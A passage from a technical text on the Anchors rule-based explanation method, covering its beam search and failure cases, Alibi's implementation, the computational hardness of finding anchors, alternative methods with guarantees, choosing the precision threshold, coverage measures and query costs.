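The bandit guarantees, with high probability, that the rules kept in each round are nearly as precise as that round's best candidates. It doesn't guarantee that the search will reach the anchor with the highest coverage. In the greedy run above, every choice was the most precise one available, so knowing every precision exactly would have changed nothing. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) note in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that the beam search has no approximation guarantee and no formal limit on the size of the rule it returns.

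One reason is that the search doesn't use coverage when choosing which B rules to keep. Suppose one single-predicate rule has a precision of 0.99 and a coverage of 0.1, and another has 0.96 and 0.5. Both are anchors at τ = 0.95, and the second is much more useful. A search with B = 1 will usually keep the first and stop. A wider beam has the same problem when there are at least B such narrow rules, and later rounds can't recover the broader rule because they only build longer ones.

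The beam can also fill up with similar rules. If the word "great" has a precision of 0.80 on its own and every other word has 0.60, then "great" combined with almost any other word will have a precision close to 0.80. With B = 10, rules containing "great" can take all ten places in the second round. From then on, the search explores only rules containing "great", much as greedy search would.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) give a harder case in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*. Their classifier computes the parity of two features, so its label depends only on whether the two are equal. Suppose the features are independent and each is equally likely to take either value. A rule that fixes both relevant features has a precision of 1, but any rule that omits either one has a precision of exactly 0.5. In the first round nothing distinguishes the relevant features from the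 others, so greedy search may add all the irrelevant ones before it finishes.

If greedy search breaks ties at random, the average result is less extreme but still bad. The search has to pick one of the two features by luck, and adding the other then clearly gives the highest precision. With 100 features, the final rule has about 35 predicates on average, although two would be enough. A beam of ten has a 19% chance of keeping at least one of the two features in the first round. Blanc and colleagues say that beam search also fails on similar functions. A parity of more features is an obvious candidate, because the search would have to collect all but one of them by luck.

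Few real classifiers compute a pure parity, but a sentiment model behaves this way on "This movie is not bad" if it labels text negative when it contains only one of the words "not" and "bad", and positive otherwise.

### What Alibi adds

The default beam width in Seldon's search code is 1, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 10. A width of 1 makes the search greedy, and for the loan applicant a greedy search will nearly always return the rule with the superfluous "long employment". Raising the beam width is the first thing to try when an anchor looks longer than it should be.

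Alibi first tests the empty rule, which has no predicates, on 100 perturbed inputs by default. If the empty rule passes, the search returns it and ends. Algorithm 2 never tests the empty rule, so it returns a rule with at least one unnecessary predicate when the classifier gives almost every input the same label.

Another option, stop_on_first, ends the search after the first round that produces an anchor. If several rules pass in that round, the code returns the one with the highest coverage. Seldon turns this option on by default for text, where it hardly affects the result because the text samplers by default keep each word with probability 1/2. A rule of k words therefore has a coverage of about 2^(−k), and a longer rule can't cover more than a shorter one. The option also doesn't change the result when the beam width is 1.

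For tables, a search with a wider beam could miss a broad rule if it stops after the first round. It could return a single predicate that holds for 25% of rows. A rule combining two independent predicates that each hold for 75% of rows would cover about 56%.

If no rule passes, Alibi collects the rules it kept in each round, runs KL-LUCB once more to find the most precise, and returns it with a warning and the flag success = False. The documentation for the text explainer describes this fallback as the rule with the highest coverage, but the code selects by precision alone.

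In the loan example with badly placed income bins, half of the applicant's income bin lay above the classifier's cut-off of 40,000. This is the same share as among all inputs, so fixing the bin doesn't change the precision. Greedy search goes from E to "E and N", which has a precision of 0.80, then adds the income bin, which leaves the precision at 0.80. The fallback picks whichever of these two rules happened to have the higher precision in its samples, so about half the time it will report an income condition that makes no difference.

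A theorem in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) sometimes shows that a precision threshold cannot be reached. Let c be the coverage of the rule that fixes every feature, and m its precision. Any shorter rule also covers the exceptions to this full rule, so its precision is at most 1 − c(1 − m). In the income example, m is 0.5, and c is 0.025 if the bin holds a quarter of the rows. This gives a limit of 0.9875, but no rule in the example gets above 0.80. The theorem therefore helps only when the full rule covers a sizeable share of inputs.

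### Reusing samples

When Alibi extends a rule, it reuses samples it has already drawn. Some of the inputs it drew for E also have a high income, so they count towards "E and I" as well. Alibi adds their results to the new candidate's record before KL-LUCB begins.

This saves many queries. In the loan example, E has 1,700 inputs by the end of the first round, of which about 850 have a high income and about 850 have no past default. Settling the second-round tie then takes roughly 2,000 new queries, compared with about 4,100 from scratch. In the third round, "E, I and N" inherits about 900 inputs, all of which match, and needs no new queries for the comparison or the acceptance test.

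The drawback is that inherited samples tend to overstate precision, because the search kept the parent rule when it did well on them. Suppose ten rules all have a true precision of 0.5, and the search keeps the one that does best on 100 inputs. Its observed precision will be about 0.577 on average. If an extension adds an irrelevant predicate that holds half the time, it inherits about 50 of these inputs, and its observed precision also starts at about 0.577.

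All extensions of one parent inherit roughly the same error, so it has little effect on the choice among them. With B = 1, all candidates extend the same parent. The error matters more in the acceptance test and when a wider beam compares extensions of different parents. It shrinks as new inputs are sampled, and in this example it falls to 0.4 percentage points after 1,000 new samples.

Tables have another problem, which isn't due to chance. Alibi pastes the rule's features into random rows, so an inherited input and a fresh one can come from different distributions. In the correlated table from the section on perturbation, 30% of applicants with long employment have a guarantor, compared with 60% overall. A fresh input for "E and I" has both features pasted in, so the guarantor probability is 0.6 and the precision is 0.80. An input inherited from "I" has long employment only because the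 original row did, so the guarantor probability is 0.3 and the precision is 0.65.

Inputs inherited from "E" would give 0.80, because income is independent of the other features in this table. When a candidate has two parents in the beam, the code uses the samples of whichever parent it reaches first, so the estimate for a rule can depend on the order in which the search built it. The UNK sampler for text doesn't have this problem because it treats each word separately.

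### How hard the problem is

Beam search can fail to find the best anchor, and there is probably no efficient algorithm that always finds it. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. They studied the problem of deciding whether a given input has a set of at most k features that fixes the label with at least a given probability. They assumed binary features, a uniform distribution and a classifier written as a Boolean circuit. In this setting, a rule with k predicates has a coverage of 2^(−k), so the smallest such set is also the anchor with the highest coverage.

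For any probability threshold of at least one half and below 1, the problem is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching through the subsets, and the PP part from computing each subset's precision, which means counting matches among exponentially many inputs.

Sampling can replace exact counting if we accept a small margin around the threshold. With a margin of 0.05, 879 samples are enough to classify a given set correctly with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the test raises that probability. But finding a small set is hard even with the margin. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above 0. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better than that.

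The proof uses a classifier that returns yes if the input solves a logic puzzle or meets every condition on a very long list. The input being explained meets all of these conditions. If the puzzle has a solution, fixing a fairly small set of features is enough to make the classifier return yes almost always. If it has no solution, a precise rule must include nearly the whole list. An algorithm that found a rule reasonably close in length to the shortest one would therefore reveal whether the puzzle can be solved, which is the standard example of an NP-hard question.

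The result also applies to black boxes. Anyone who has the circuit can use it to answer queries, so an efficient method that needed only queries would also solve the problem for circuits. However, Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case, and people routinely solve many NP-hard problems. The result rules out a general guarantee, but a particular loan model may still be easy to explain.

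Later work looked at specific types of model. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that for decision trees the question's complexity drops from NP^PP to NP, so a logarithmic number of calls to an NP solver finds the smallest set. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that for neural networks with ReLU activations, approximating the smallest set is still NP-hard to within nearly the same factor as for circuits.

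Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, attribute much of the difficulty to the way precision can fall when a rule grows. This also limits the deletion pass suggested above. Suppose a classifier approves every input except those with exactly one of two rare flags. Each flag occurs independently in 2% of inputs, and the instance being explained has both. The empty rule has a precision of 0.96. The rule with both flags has a precision of 1, but deleting either flag lowers its precision to 0.02. A pass that deletes one predicate at a time would therefore stop immediately and miss the empty rule.

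Bassan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding a rule from which no condition can be removed is NP-hard, even for decision trees with independent features. For neural networks and tree ensembles, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest set of conditions within any bounded factor unless P = NP. This holds even if the data distribution is a dataset with a single row.

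The problem is easier if one looks for a single set of features for the whole model and averages the precision over all inputs. This average never falls when a feature is added, so deleting features one at a time does end at a set that can't be reduced further. But such a set describes the model in general, so it wouldn't tell the loan applicant which facts about them were enough.

### Methods with guarantees

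Linear models are an exception to the hardness results. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives each feature a score equal to the size of its weight, with a positive sign if the instance's value supports the prediction and a negative sign otherwise. With binary features and a uniform distribution, no set of k features has higher precision than the k with the highest scores. In one example, five features have scores of 5, 3, 2, −1 and −1. Adding the first three in that order raises the precision from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.875 and then 1.

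Their algorithm estimates precision by sampling and uses binary search to find the right k. It returns the smallest set for some threshold within ε of the requested one, because meeting the requested threshold exactly is a hard counting problem. The algorithm requires the model's weights and is slow. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a failure parameter of 0.01, it needs more than a hundred million samples for each step of the binary search, by its sampling formula.

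They also prove that deletion works for linear models whenever the features are independent, even if they aren't uniform. If the precision falls below the threshold whichever single feature is removed, no smaller subset of the rule reaches it either. Someone explaining a logistic regression on binary features could therefore add a deletion pass to Anchors with some confidence, though sampling error and correlations between features could still mislead it.

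For black-box models, Blanc and colleagues replace precision with noise sensitivity, the probability that the label changes when each feature has a small chance of being redrawn. Their algorithm adds the feature that most reduces this probability when fixed. It then sets that feature to the instance's value and repeats.

This solves the parity example. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the label changes with probability 0.095. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers this to 0.05, and fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged. The algorithm therefore finds both relevant features straight away, even though fixing either one alone doesn't affect precision.

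The number of queries and the size of the rule are both polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the classifier's average certificate complexity, where ε is the allowed share of exceptions and δ is the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. Average certificate complexity is the size of the smallest set of features that guarantees an input's label, averaged over all inputs. The number of queries is also polynomial in the number of features. The theorem assumes binary features and a uniform distribution. The hardness results don't apply because the theorem guarantees success only on most inputs and does not guarantee the shortest rule for a given input. It only bounds the rule's size in terms of the average certificate complexity.

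If we set the unstated constants to 1, the steps of the proof give a polynomial size limit above 10^67 for an average certificate complexity of 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. No real input has that many features, so at these settings the theorem does not restrict the length of the rule. Choosing features by noise sensitivity may still be useful in practice.

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, call that algorithm's running time prohibitive and use a constraint solver instead. They draw a sample of inputs, label it with the classifier, and have the solver find the rule that uses at most k features and makes the fewest errors on the sample. An error is an input that satisfies the rule but has a different label from the input being explained, or one that has the same label but doesn't satisfy the rule. This favours rules that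 are precise and broad.

In the loan example, the expected error rate is 0.225 for "I and N", 0.275 for E and 0.35 for "E, I and N". With k = 2 and a large enough sample, the solver would return "I and N", the best anchor. With k = 1 it would return E, whose precision is only 0.70, because the method limits rule length but sets no precision threshold.

Koriche and colleagues prove that, averaged over inputs, the share of exceptions to a rule is at most this error rate. The bound can be loose, since "I and N" has no exceptions. In their experiments, the method was more precise than Anchors by a statistically significant margin, and solving times were reasonable. It looks like the most practical of these alternatives for a table with a few dozen binary features.

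These last two guarantees are averages over inputs, but a user usually wants an explanation for one particular input. Koriche and colleagues' 2026 paper on linear explanations proves a bound for each individual input. Their method fits a linear model with at most k non-zero weights that exactly reproduces the prediction at the instance. The expected error on inputs that the linear model can't distinguish from the instance is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the model's overall fitting error, where σ controls how close the perturbed inputs stay to the instance.

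With k = 5 and σ = 2, each binary feature has about a 12% chance of changing, and this factor is 1.9. Under the uniform distribution (σ = 0), it is 32, so the bound is useful mainly for small perturbations. The result is also a set of weights instead of a rule, so a reader would have to do arithmetic to find out whether it applies to another case.

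## Setting the precision threshold and reading the coverage

All of these searches use a fixed precision threshold τ, but changing τ can produce a different rule for the same prediction. For the loan applicant, the table lists the rules that qualify at each of three thresholds, with their precisions in brackets.

| Coverage | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | E (0.70), I (0.65), N (0.65) | none | none |
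| 0.25 | I and N (1.00), E and I (0.80), E and N (0.80) | the same three | I and N (1.00) |
| 0.125 | E, I and N (1.00) | the same | the same |
| 0.10 | I, N and no guarantor (1.00) | the same | the same |
| 0.05 | all four (1.00) | the same | the same |
| Number of rules | 9 | 6 | 4 |

At τ = 0.6, three single predicates tie for the highest coverage. One of them is long employment, which had no effect on this applicant's approval. At τ = 0.75, three rules tie again, and two of them include long employment. Algorithm 2 replaces its best anchor only when a new one has strictly higher coverage, so it keeps whichever tied rule it checks first. "I and N" has the highest coverage on its own only when τ is above 0.80. Raising τ from 0.75 to 0.95 therefore removes two misleading rules without reducing coverage here.

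A greedy search exaggerates how much coverage is lost by raising the threshold. It returns E at τ = 0.6, "E and I" or "E and N" at 0.75, and "E, I and N" at 0.95, so coverage halves at each step. Part of that loss comes from the search, which misses a rule with coverage 0.25 that also qualifies at 0.95.

### What one more predicate does

Every input that satisfies a longer rule also satisfies the shorter rule it extends, so adding a predicate can't raise coverage. Precision can go either way. A new predicate a splits the inputs of rule A into two groups, and the precision of A is the weighted average of the two:

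prec(A) = w · prec(A, a true) + (1 − w) · prec(A, a false)

Here w is the share of A's inputs for which a is true. For the empty rule and "no guarantor" this gives

0.475 = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.625

If the two groups differ in precision, one is above the average and the other is below it. A rule can only use facts that are true of the applicant, and this applicant has no guarantor, so they belong to the group with the lower approval rate.

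This also affects how far a reader can trust a rule when they know more about a case than the rule mentions. At τ = 0.6, "long employment" qualifies with a precision of 0.70, but among people with long employment and no guarantor the approval rate is 0.25. In the worst case, all the exceptions to a rule with precision p fall in one subgroup. If that subgroup makes up a share w of the covered inputs, its precision is at least

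1 − (1 − p)/w

With p = 0.95, a subgroup containing half of the covered inputs has a precision of at least 0.90. This lower limit falls to 0.50 for a tenth of the inputs and to 0 for a twentieth. Only a precision of 1 guarantees high precision in every subgroup. The "long employment" anchor in the section on perturbation had a precision of 0.9625, and 5% of its inputs had no guarantor. The lower limit for that group was 1 − 0.0375/0.05 = 0.25, which was exactly its approval rate.

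### Three quantities called coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage as the probability that a rule applies to a sample from D, while Seldon's documentation defines it as the proportion of the population that satisfies the rule. For tables the two definitions nearly agree, because an unrestricted perturbed input is a random row of the dataset. In one of Seldon's examples, the model predicts that a person earns at most 50,000. The anchor is "never married, and living as someone's own child", and its coverage of 0.13 means that about 13% of the rows match.

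For text the two can differ widely, because D consists of altered copies of a single text. The default sampler keeps each word with probability 1/2, so a rule of k words has a coverage of 2^(−k). Maximising coverage is therefore the same as minimising the rule's length, as Lopardo and Garreau (2022) point out in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*. Keeping words with a different probability changes the coverage values but not the ranking of rules. The same holds for images if the sampler keeps each patch with a fixed probability.

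Coverage under this sampler therefore depends only on the number of words in the rule. The rules "good" and "indie" both get 0.5, although far more reviews contain "good". The third kind of coverage, the share of real texts in a collection that the rule applies to, distinguishes them. The four-word restaurant anchor from the first section has a coverage of 0.12 by this measure and 0.0625 under the sampler.

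The two measures can also rank rules differently. Suppose "sublime" alone and "very" with "good" both reach the threshold for some review. The sampler gives them coverages of 0.5 and 0.25, so the method picks "sublime". If 0.1% of real reviews contain "sublime" and 8% contain both "very" and "good", the method has picked the rule that applies to far fewer reviews. Anyone with a collection of texts can check this by counting which ones contain the words, without querying the classifier.

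A coverage figure also depends on how common the predicted label is. Let b be the share of D that gets this label, which is the precision of the empty rule. A rule with coverage c and precision p accounts for a share c · p of all inputs, and this can't exceed b. So

c ≤ b/p

In the loan example, the share of inputs approved, b, is 0.475, so no rule that predicts approval with a precision of at least 0.95 can cover more than half of the inputs. The rule "I and N" covers a quarter of the inputs, which is 0.25/0.475, or 53%, of all approvals. If only 3% of inputs get a label, no anchor for that label at τ = 0.95 can cover more than 3.2% of inputs, so low coverage for a rare label doesn't indicate a poor search.

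### Coverage in the 2018 experiments

In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues measured precision and coverage with simulated users. They trained three models on each of three tables, found an anchor at τ = 0.95 for every instance in a validation set, and applied each anchor to a separate test set. The simulated user predicted the anchor's label for every test row that satisfied the rule and made no prediction for the others. Coverage here is the share of test rows that got a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that matched the model.

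| Data and model | Precision, anchors | Coverage, anchors | Precision, LIME applied everywhere | Coverage, LIME with tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, logistic regression | 95.6% | 10.7% | 81.0% | 21.6% |
| Census income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 9.7% | 81.0% | 20.2% |
| Census income, neural network | 95.6% | 7.6% | 79.6% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 95.8% | 6.8% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
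| Reoffending, boosted trees | 94.8% | 4.8% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| Reoffending, neural network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 65.7% | 1.5% |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7% | 28.6% | 80.2% | 12.2% |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3% | 28.4% | 79.9% | 9.1% |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7% | 16.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

The results range from 99.7% precision with 28.6% coverage for logistic regression on the lending data to 93.4% precision with 1.1% coverage for the neural network on the reoffending data. Some anchors for the boosted trees suggest why the lending results are so good. One predicts a bad loan from a single condition, a FICO credit score of at most 649. An anchor from the reoffending data has five conditions: male, black, one to five prior offences, not married, and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from such rules that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

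Coverage depends on the model as well as the data. On the reoffending data, it falls from 6.8% for logistic regression to 1.1% for the neural network. The network's decision boundary is probably less regular, so its anchors have to be more specific.

Two of the averages are below 95% even though τ was 0.95. The threshold applies to perturbed inputs, whereas these averages come from real rows. The search also favours rules that did well on its samples, partly by chance, and such rules tend to do less well on new data.

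Low coverage makes the precision of individual anchors hard to measure. With 1,000 test rows, a rule with 1.1% coverage applies to 11 of them, and one exception lowers its measured precision to 91%. Such errors can raise or lower measured precision, so they should mostly cancel in an average over many anchors and probably don't explain the shortfall. Even when the average is above 95%, many individual rules can be below 95%.

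The LIME columns show the trade-off between precision and coverage. A user who applies LIME's weights to every test row is right 66% to 81% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME only when the linear model's probability exceeded a cutoff, which they tuned on the test set to match the anchors' precision. LIME then covered more rows than anchors did in five of the nine cases. A real user couldn't tune the cutoff this way, and the cutoffs needed ranged from 67% to 91%.

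### Covering more cases with several anchors

A single anchor that covers 5% of cases leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained, but several anchors can cover much more. Ribeiro and colleagues select them greedily, starting with the anchor that covers the most validation instances and then repeatedly adding the one that covers the most instances not yet covered.

In the loan example, suppose every possible applicant has received their best anchor at τ = 0.95. There are six different rules, and the greedy selection takes them in this order:

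| Rule | Prediction | Newly covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor and long employment | approve | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| low income and short employment | reject | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| high income and no past default | approve | 0.175 | 0.725 |
| past default and no guarantor | reject | 0.15 | 0.875 |
| past default and short employment | reject | 0.075 | 0.95 |
| low income and no guarantor | reject | 0.05 | 1.00 |

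The third rule has a coverage of 0.25 but adds only 0.175, because the first rule already covers some of its inputs. The more rules a set contains, the less any given rule can add to it. This property, called submodularity, ensures that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the coverage of the best set of the same size.

For the boosted trees, Ribeiro and colleagues report that ten anchors cover about 50% of cases, apparently on the reoffending data, where one anchor covers 4.8% on average. Ten average anchors would cover 48% if they never overlapped and about 39% if they overlapped as independent events would, so the selected anchors must have been broader than average or have rarely overlapped. About half of the cases still had no explanation, and an input can satisfy two anchors with opposite predictions.

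### Raising the threshold on census data

The simulated-user experiment used only one threshold. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, tried three on the census income data, explaining a boosted-tree model's predictions for 100 people. The averages were:

| τ | Predicates per rule | Coverage | Precision | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.234 | 0.887 | 0.293 |
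| 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.225 | 0.893 | 0.294 |
| 0.95 | 2.66 | 0.174 | 0.930 | 0.303 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 changed very little. Precision rises in jumps as predicates are added, so a rule that passes 0.80 often passes 0.90 too. Raising it to 0.95 increased precision by 3.7 percentage points, but added nearly one predicate per rule and reduced coverage by 23%.

At τ = 0.90 and 0.95, the average precision is below the threshold, so some of the rules must have fallen short. State and colleagues took precision and coverage directly from the Anchors package, so the shortfall can't come from a change from perturbed inputs to real people. The package returned a rule for each of the 100 people, probably including some for whom no rule met the threshold.

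REASONX, the tool that State and colleagues developed, trains a small decision tree to imitate the model and uses the tree's path for the person as the rule. With trees of depth 3, the rules had a precision of 0.964 to 0.979 and a coverage of 0.607 to 0.694. REASONX gave no rule for 19% to 30% of the people, because the tree's prediction differed from the model's or its confidence was too low. Even if these cases count as zero coverage, the average coverage is about 0.49, nearly three times that of Anchors at τ = 0.95.

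This suggests that much broader high-precision rules existed for many of these people. Anchors may have missed them because it cuts at quantiles by default, whereas the tree uses the model's labels to place its cuts. Another possible reason is that the beam search selects which rules to keep without regard to coverage.

REASONX took 0.009 to 0.016 seconds per explanation, so Anchors was roughly 18 to 34 times slower. State and colleagues attribute the difference to the many model queries that Anchors makes for each explanation. The timings leave out initialisation, and REASONX has to train its tree before the first explanation.

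### Empty and very long anchors

According to Seldon's documentation, an empty anchor indicates that no particular subset of features is necessary for the prediction. The classifier may still use its inputs. Suppose a fraud detector uses the amount, the country and the time of day to flag 3% of payments. For any payment it lets through, the empty rule has a precision of 0.97. A user who wants to see these features can raise τ to 0.99, so that the search has to find conditions that reduce the flagged share from 3% to 1% or less. Explaining a flagged payment would also show these features.

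The nine-predicate census anchor for a man close to the decision boundary is the opposite extreme. Ribeiro and colleagues say that predictions for very rare classes can also need such specific rules. They suggest that a linear explanation may be more useful near the boundary, but warn that users may still apply it too widely.

The classifier's probability for its prediction, if available, can help explain why a rule is long. A value near 0.5 supports the explanation that the instance lies near the decision boundary. If the value is 0.99 and the rule still needs nine predicates, badly placed bins or unrealistic pasted rows are more likely causes.

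Alibi also stores the precision and coverage of the shorter rules the search went through. If a long rule reached a precision of 0.93 after two predicates and needed seven more to reach 0.95, the two-predicate version is probably the better explanation. With this record, users can see much of the effect of changing τ without running the search again.

### What an anchor below precision 1 can rule out

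Günther, Szabados and colleagues proved the first section's theorem on anchors in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They have since changed the paper's title.

Their definition starts from a set of functions that the classifier could be, such as all decision trees. Knowing the prediction for x narrows this set to the functions that give the same output for x. Knowing the anchor and its precision narrows it further, to the functions for which the anchor also has that precision. The explanation is informative for a given n if, with positive probability over random samples of n inputs, some function in the first narrowed set gives outputs on the sample that no function in the second gives.

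The original version of the paper compared the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. The current version compares the possible outputs directly. An explanation that only rules out a few odd functions doesn't count as informative under either definition.

The theorem concerns continuous features. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is always informative, but a less precise one is informative only if the trees have a known maximum depth and the sample is large enough.

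For trees of unlimited depth, the proof constructs a tree to fit any given sample. Suppose the rule has a precision of 0.95 and the sample contains 1,000 inputs that satisfy it, all with the opposite label to x. The tree puts a tiny box around each input, containing at most 0.005% of the rule's probability, so together the boxes take up at most the 5% of exceptions that the rule allows. If they take up less, the tree adds exceptions elsewhere until they make up exactly 5%. It gives the rest of the region the same label as x. All 1,000 inputs then get the opposite label, and the rule still has a precision of 0.95. An unlimited tree can have as many boxes as the sample requires, so the anchor never excludes any labelling.

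A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it can divide the input space into only that many boxes. The proof places the sample in a small area, with labels that alternate so often that the tree needs all its leaves to separate them. No splits remain for the rest of the region, so the points at the edge of the sample determine its label. Those points can be labeled so that most of the region gets the wrong label, which rules out a precision of 0.95. Some tree of depth K fits this sample, but no such tree also gives the anchor its stated precision. The argument is simpler for a precision of 1, where a single sampled input in the region with the opposite label is enough.

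The negative result has limited force against Anchors, because the definition counts every possible labelling, however unlikely. For a fixed classifier and a rule with a precision of 0.95, each random input that satisfies the rule has a 5% chance of being an exception, so the chance that all 1,000 are exceptions is 0.05^1000. This calculation doesn't apply in the proof, where the tree is chosen after the sample is drawn. If applicants arrive at random from the distribution used to measure precision, 95% of those who satisfy the rule will get the predicted label, even from an arbitrarily complicated model. The theorem is more relevant to a particular applicant who differs from the others in some known way, because the exceptions might all be people like them.

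The positive result for bounded trees is also limited, because the proof needs a sample that uses every leaf, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million. An explanation that is informative in this sense may still provide too little information to be useful, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount to future work. They also say the negative results extend to sets of explanations, so using ten covering anchors doesn't avoid the problem.

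The theorem doesn't apply to the loan example, where the features are yes-or-no and there are only 16 possible inputs. There, even an imperfect rule can reveal a lot. Take "E and I", with a precision of 0.80. The inputs it covers fall into four groups:

| Group | Share of the rule's inputs |
|---|---|
| no past default, guarantor | 0.30 |
| no past default, no guarantor | 0.20 |
| past default, guarantor | 0.30 |
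| past default, no guarantor | 0.20 |

The exceptions make up exactly 0.20, so they must be one of the two groups without a guarantor. The applicant was approved and belongs to the group without a past default, so the rejected group must be the one with a past default. Someone who knows D and the exact precision can therefore work out the classifier's label for everyone the rule covers. A precision of 0.80 estimated from samples would support the same conclusion less firmly.

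### Choosing τ

The threshold τ should be well above b, the share of perturbed inputs that get the predicted label without any rule. Labelling a hundred or so unrestricted perturbed inputs gives a rough estimate of b. In the census data, 76% of people earn at most $50,000. If the model predicts this label about as often, a rule at τ = 0.80 may reduce the share of exceptions only from 24% to 20%, which explains very little. At τ = 0.95, the share falls to 5%, about a fifth of what it was. Reducing exceptions to a fifth would require a τ of about 0.90 when b is 0.5, and 0.994 when b is 0.97.

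A lower threshold can be useful for rare labels. If the detector flags 3% of all payments but 60% of those that satisfy a rule, payments that satisfy the rule are 20 times as likely to be flagged as payments overall. At τ = 0.95 the search would reject this rule and might return one that covers hardly any payments.

The cost of a wrong generalisation gives another lower limit. Suppose that each time a user applies the rule correctly they save an amount g, and each time they apply it wrongly they lose L. With precision p, the average gain per covered case is

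p · g − (1 − p) · L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(L + g). A threshold of 0.95 therefore suits a user for whom one error cancels out 19 correct uses. If an error cancels out only four, 0.80 is enough, and if it cancels out 99, τ should be at least 0.99.

Rules can be compared by multiplying each rule's average gain by its coverage. In the loan example, "I and N" gains 0.25g per applicant because it is never wrong. "Long employment" gains 0.5 × (0.7g − 0.3L), which is higher only if L is less than two thirds of g. The broader rule is therefore better only when errors do little harm, for example when someone wants a quick first impression of the model. A single threshold isn't enough for this comparison, since it only sets a minimum precision.

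These calculations treat all errors alike. If it matters who the exceptions are, the limit for subgroups is a better guide. The rule needs a precision of 0.99 to ensure a precision of at least 0.90 in every group that makes up a tenth of the covered inputs.

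## Counting and reducing the model queries

A lower τ usually makes a search faster, because shorter rules qualify and the search needs fewer rounds. Yu and colleagues note that drawing and labelling perturbed inputs takes up most of the running time, so running time depends mainly on the number of queries. If the classifier is a language model behind a paid interface, every query also costs money.

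### A query budget

For one explanation in Alibi, the total is

queries = start + (comparing + testing, summed over all rounds) + examples

The search starts by querying the model on 100 inputs for the empty rule. It then compares rules using KL-LUCB, which samples two batches of 100 inputs per step. Testing whether the kept rules reach τ may take further sampling. At the end, Seldon's code shows examples for the anchor and its shorter versions, so it draws one more batch for any of these rules that it never sampled directly. The 10,000 inputs for estimating coverage need no queries, because whether a rule applies to an input doesn't depend on the label.

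For the loan applicant, Alibi's default settings give the following budget if the observed precisions equal the true ones:

| Stage | Queries |
|---|---|
| Empty rule | 100 |
| Comparing four single predicates | 1,800 |
| Comparing three pairs that contain long employment | 600 |
| Comparing two triples | 0 |
| Testing the kept rules | 0 |
| Examples for the final rule | 100 |
| Total | 2,600 |

The search uses nearly all its queries to compare rules with close precisions, first 0.70 against 0.65 and then two pairs at 0.80. The third round and the tests need no new queries because the rules already have enough inputs from earlier rounds. The greedy search still returns a rule that includes the unnecessary condition "long employment".

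A wider beam needs fewer queries here. With B = 10, the code keeps all four single predicates and then all six pairs, so it never has to compare them. It uses 100 queries on the empty rule, 100 on testing "high income and no past default", and 100 on examples. These 300 queries are enough to find the best anchor.

This works only while the beam can hold every candidate. With 12 features, one predicate each, and B = 10, the first round has 12 candidates and keeps 10. Extending each of these with one of the 11 other predicates gives 110 results, many of them the same pair in a different order. They cover all 66 possible pairs except the pair of the two discarded predicates, so the second round has 65 candidates. The third round has between 55 and 94, depending on how much the ten kept pairs overlap, unless the search has already found an anchor and can discard some candidates for low coverage.

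The number of queries depends on the candidates' precisions as well as on how many candidates there are. Suppose ten of the 65 pairs have a precision of 0.85 and the others 0.65. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and Alibi's exploration rate, the approximation from the section on KL-LUCB gives about 20,000 queries for this round without inherited inputs. If all 65 have a precision of 0.80, it gives about 170,000, even though any ten of them would be equally good choices.

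Testing can also take many queries when the kept rules have precisions close to τ. With δ = 0.05, the paper's test needs about 2,700 inputs for a rule with 96% matches, so it needs about 27,000 for ten such rules. Alibi's more lenient test, at its default δ of 0.1, needs about 2,800 for all ten.

### Settings that reduce the cost

Goerke and Lang, who wrote a guide to an R package for Anchors, give a general limit on the running time for p features:

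O( B · p² + p² · MAB(B · p, B) )

MAB(B · p, B) is the computation the bandit algorithm needs to pick B rules from B · p candidates. The search makes one such selection in each of at most p rounds, so a factor of p would be enough in the second term. The formula shows that long inputs require a lot of computation, but it doesn't show how much near-ties add, because that is included in the MAB term.

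| Change | Effect on queries | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ε from 0.1 to 0.15 | The loan search with B = 1 falls from roughly 5,600 to 2,600 | A kept rule may be up to 0.15 less precise than the best candidate |
| Raise δ from 0.05 to 0.1 | A rule without mismatches passes the paper's test after 45 inputs instead of 59 | Twice the allowed risk of a wrong decision |
| Lower τ from 0.95 to 0.90 | The same test needs 22 inputs instead of 45 at δ = 0.1 | Twice as many exceptions to the rule |
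| Use quartiles instead of deciles | Three candidates per numeric feature instead of nine | Cuts may lie further from where the label changes |
| Limit the length of rules | Fewer rounds | The search fails if the prediction needs a longer rule |
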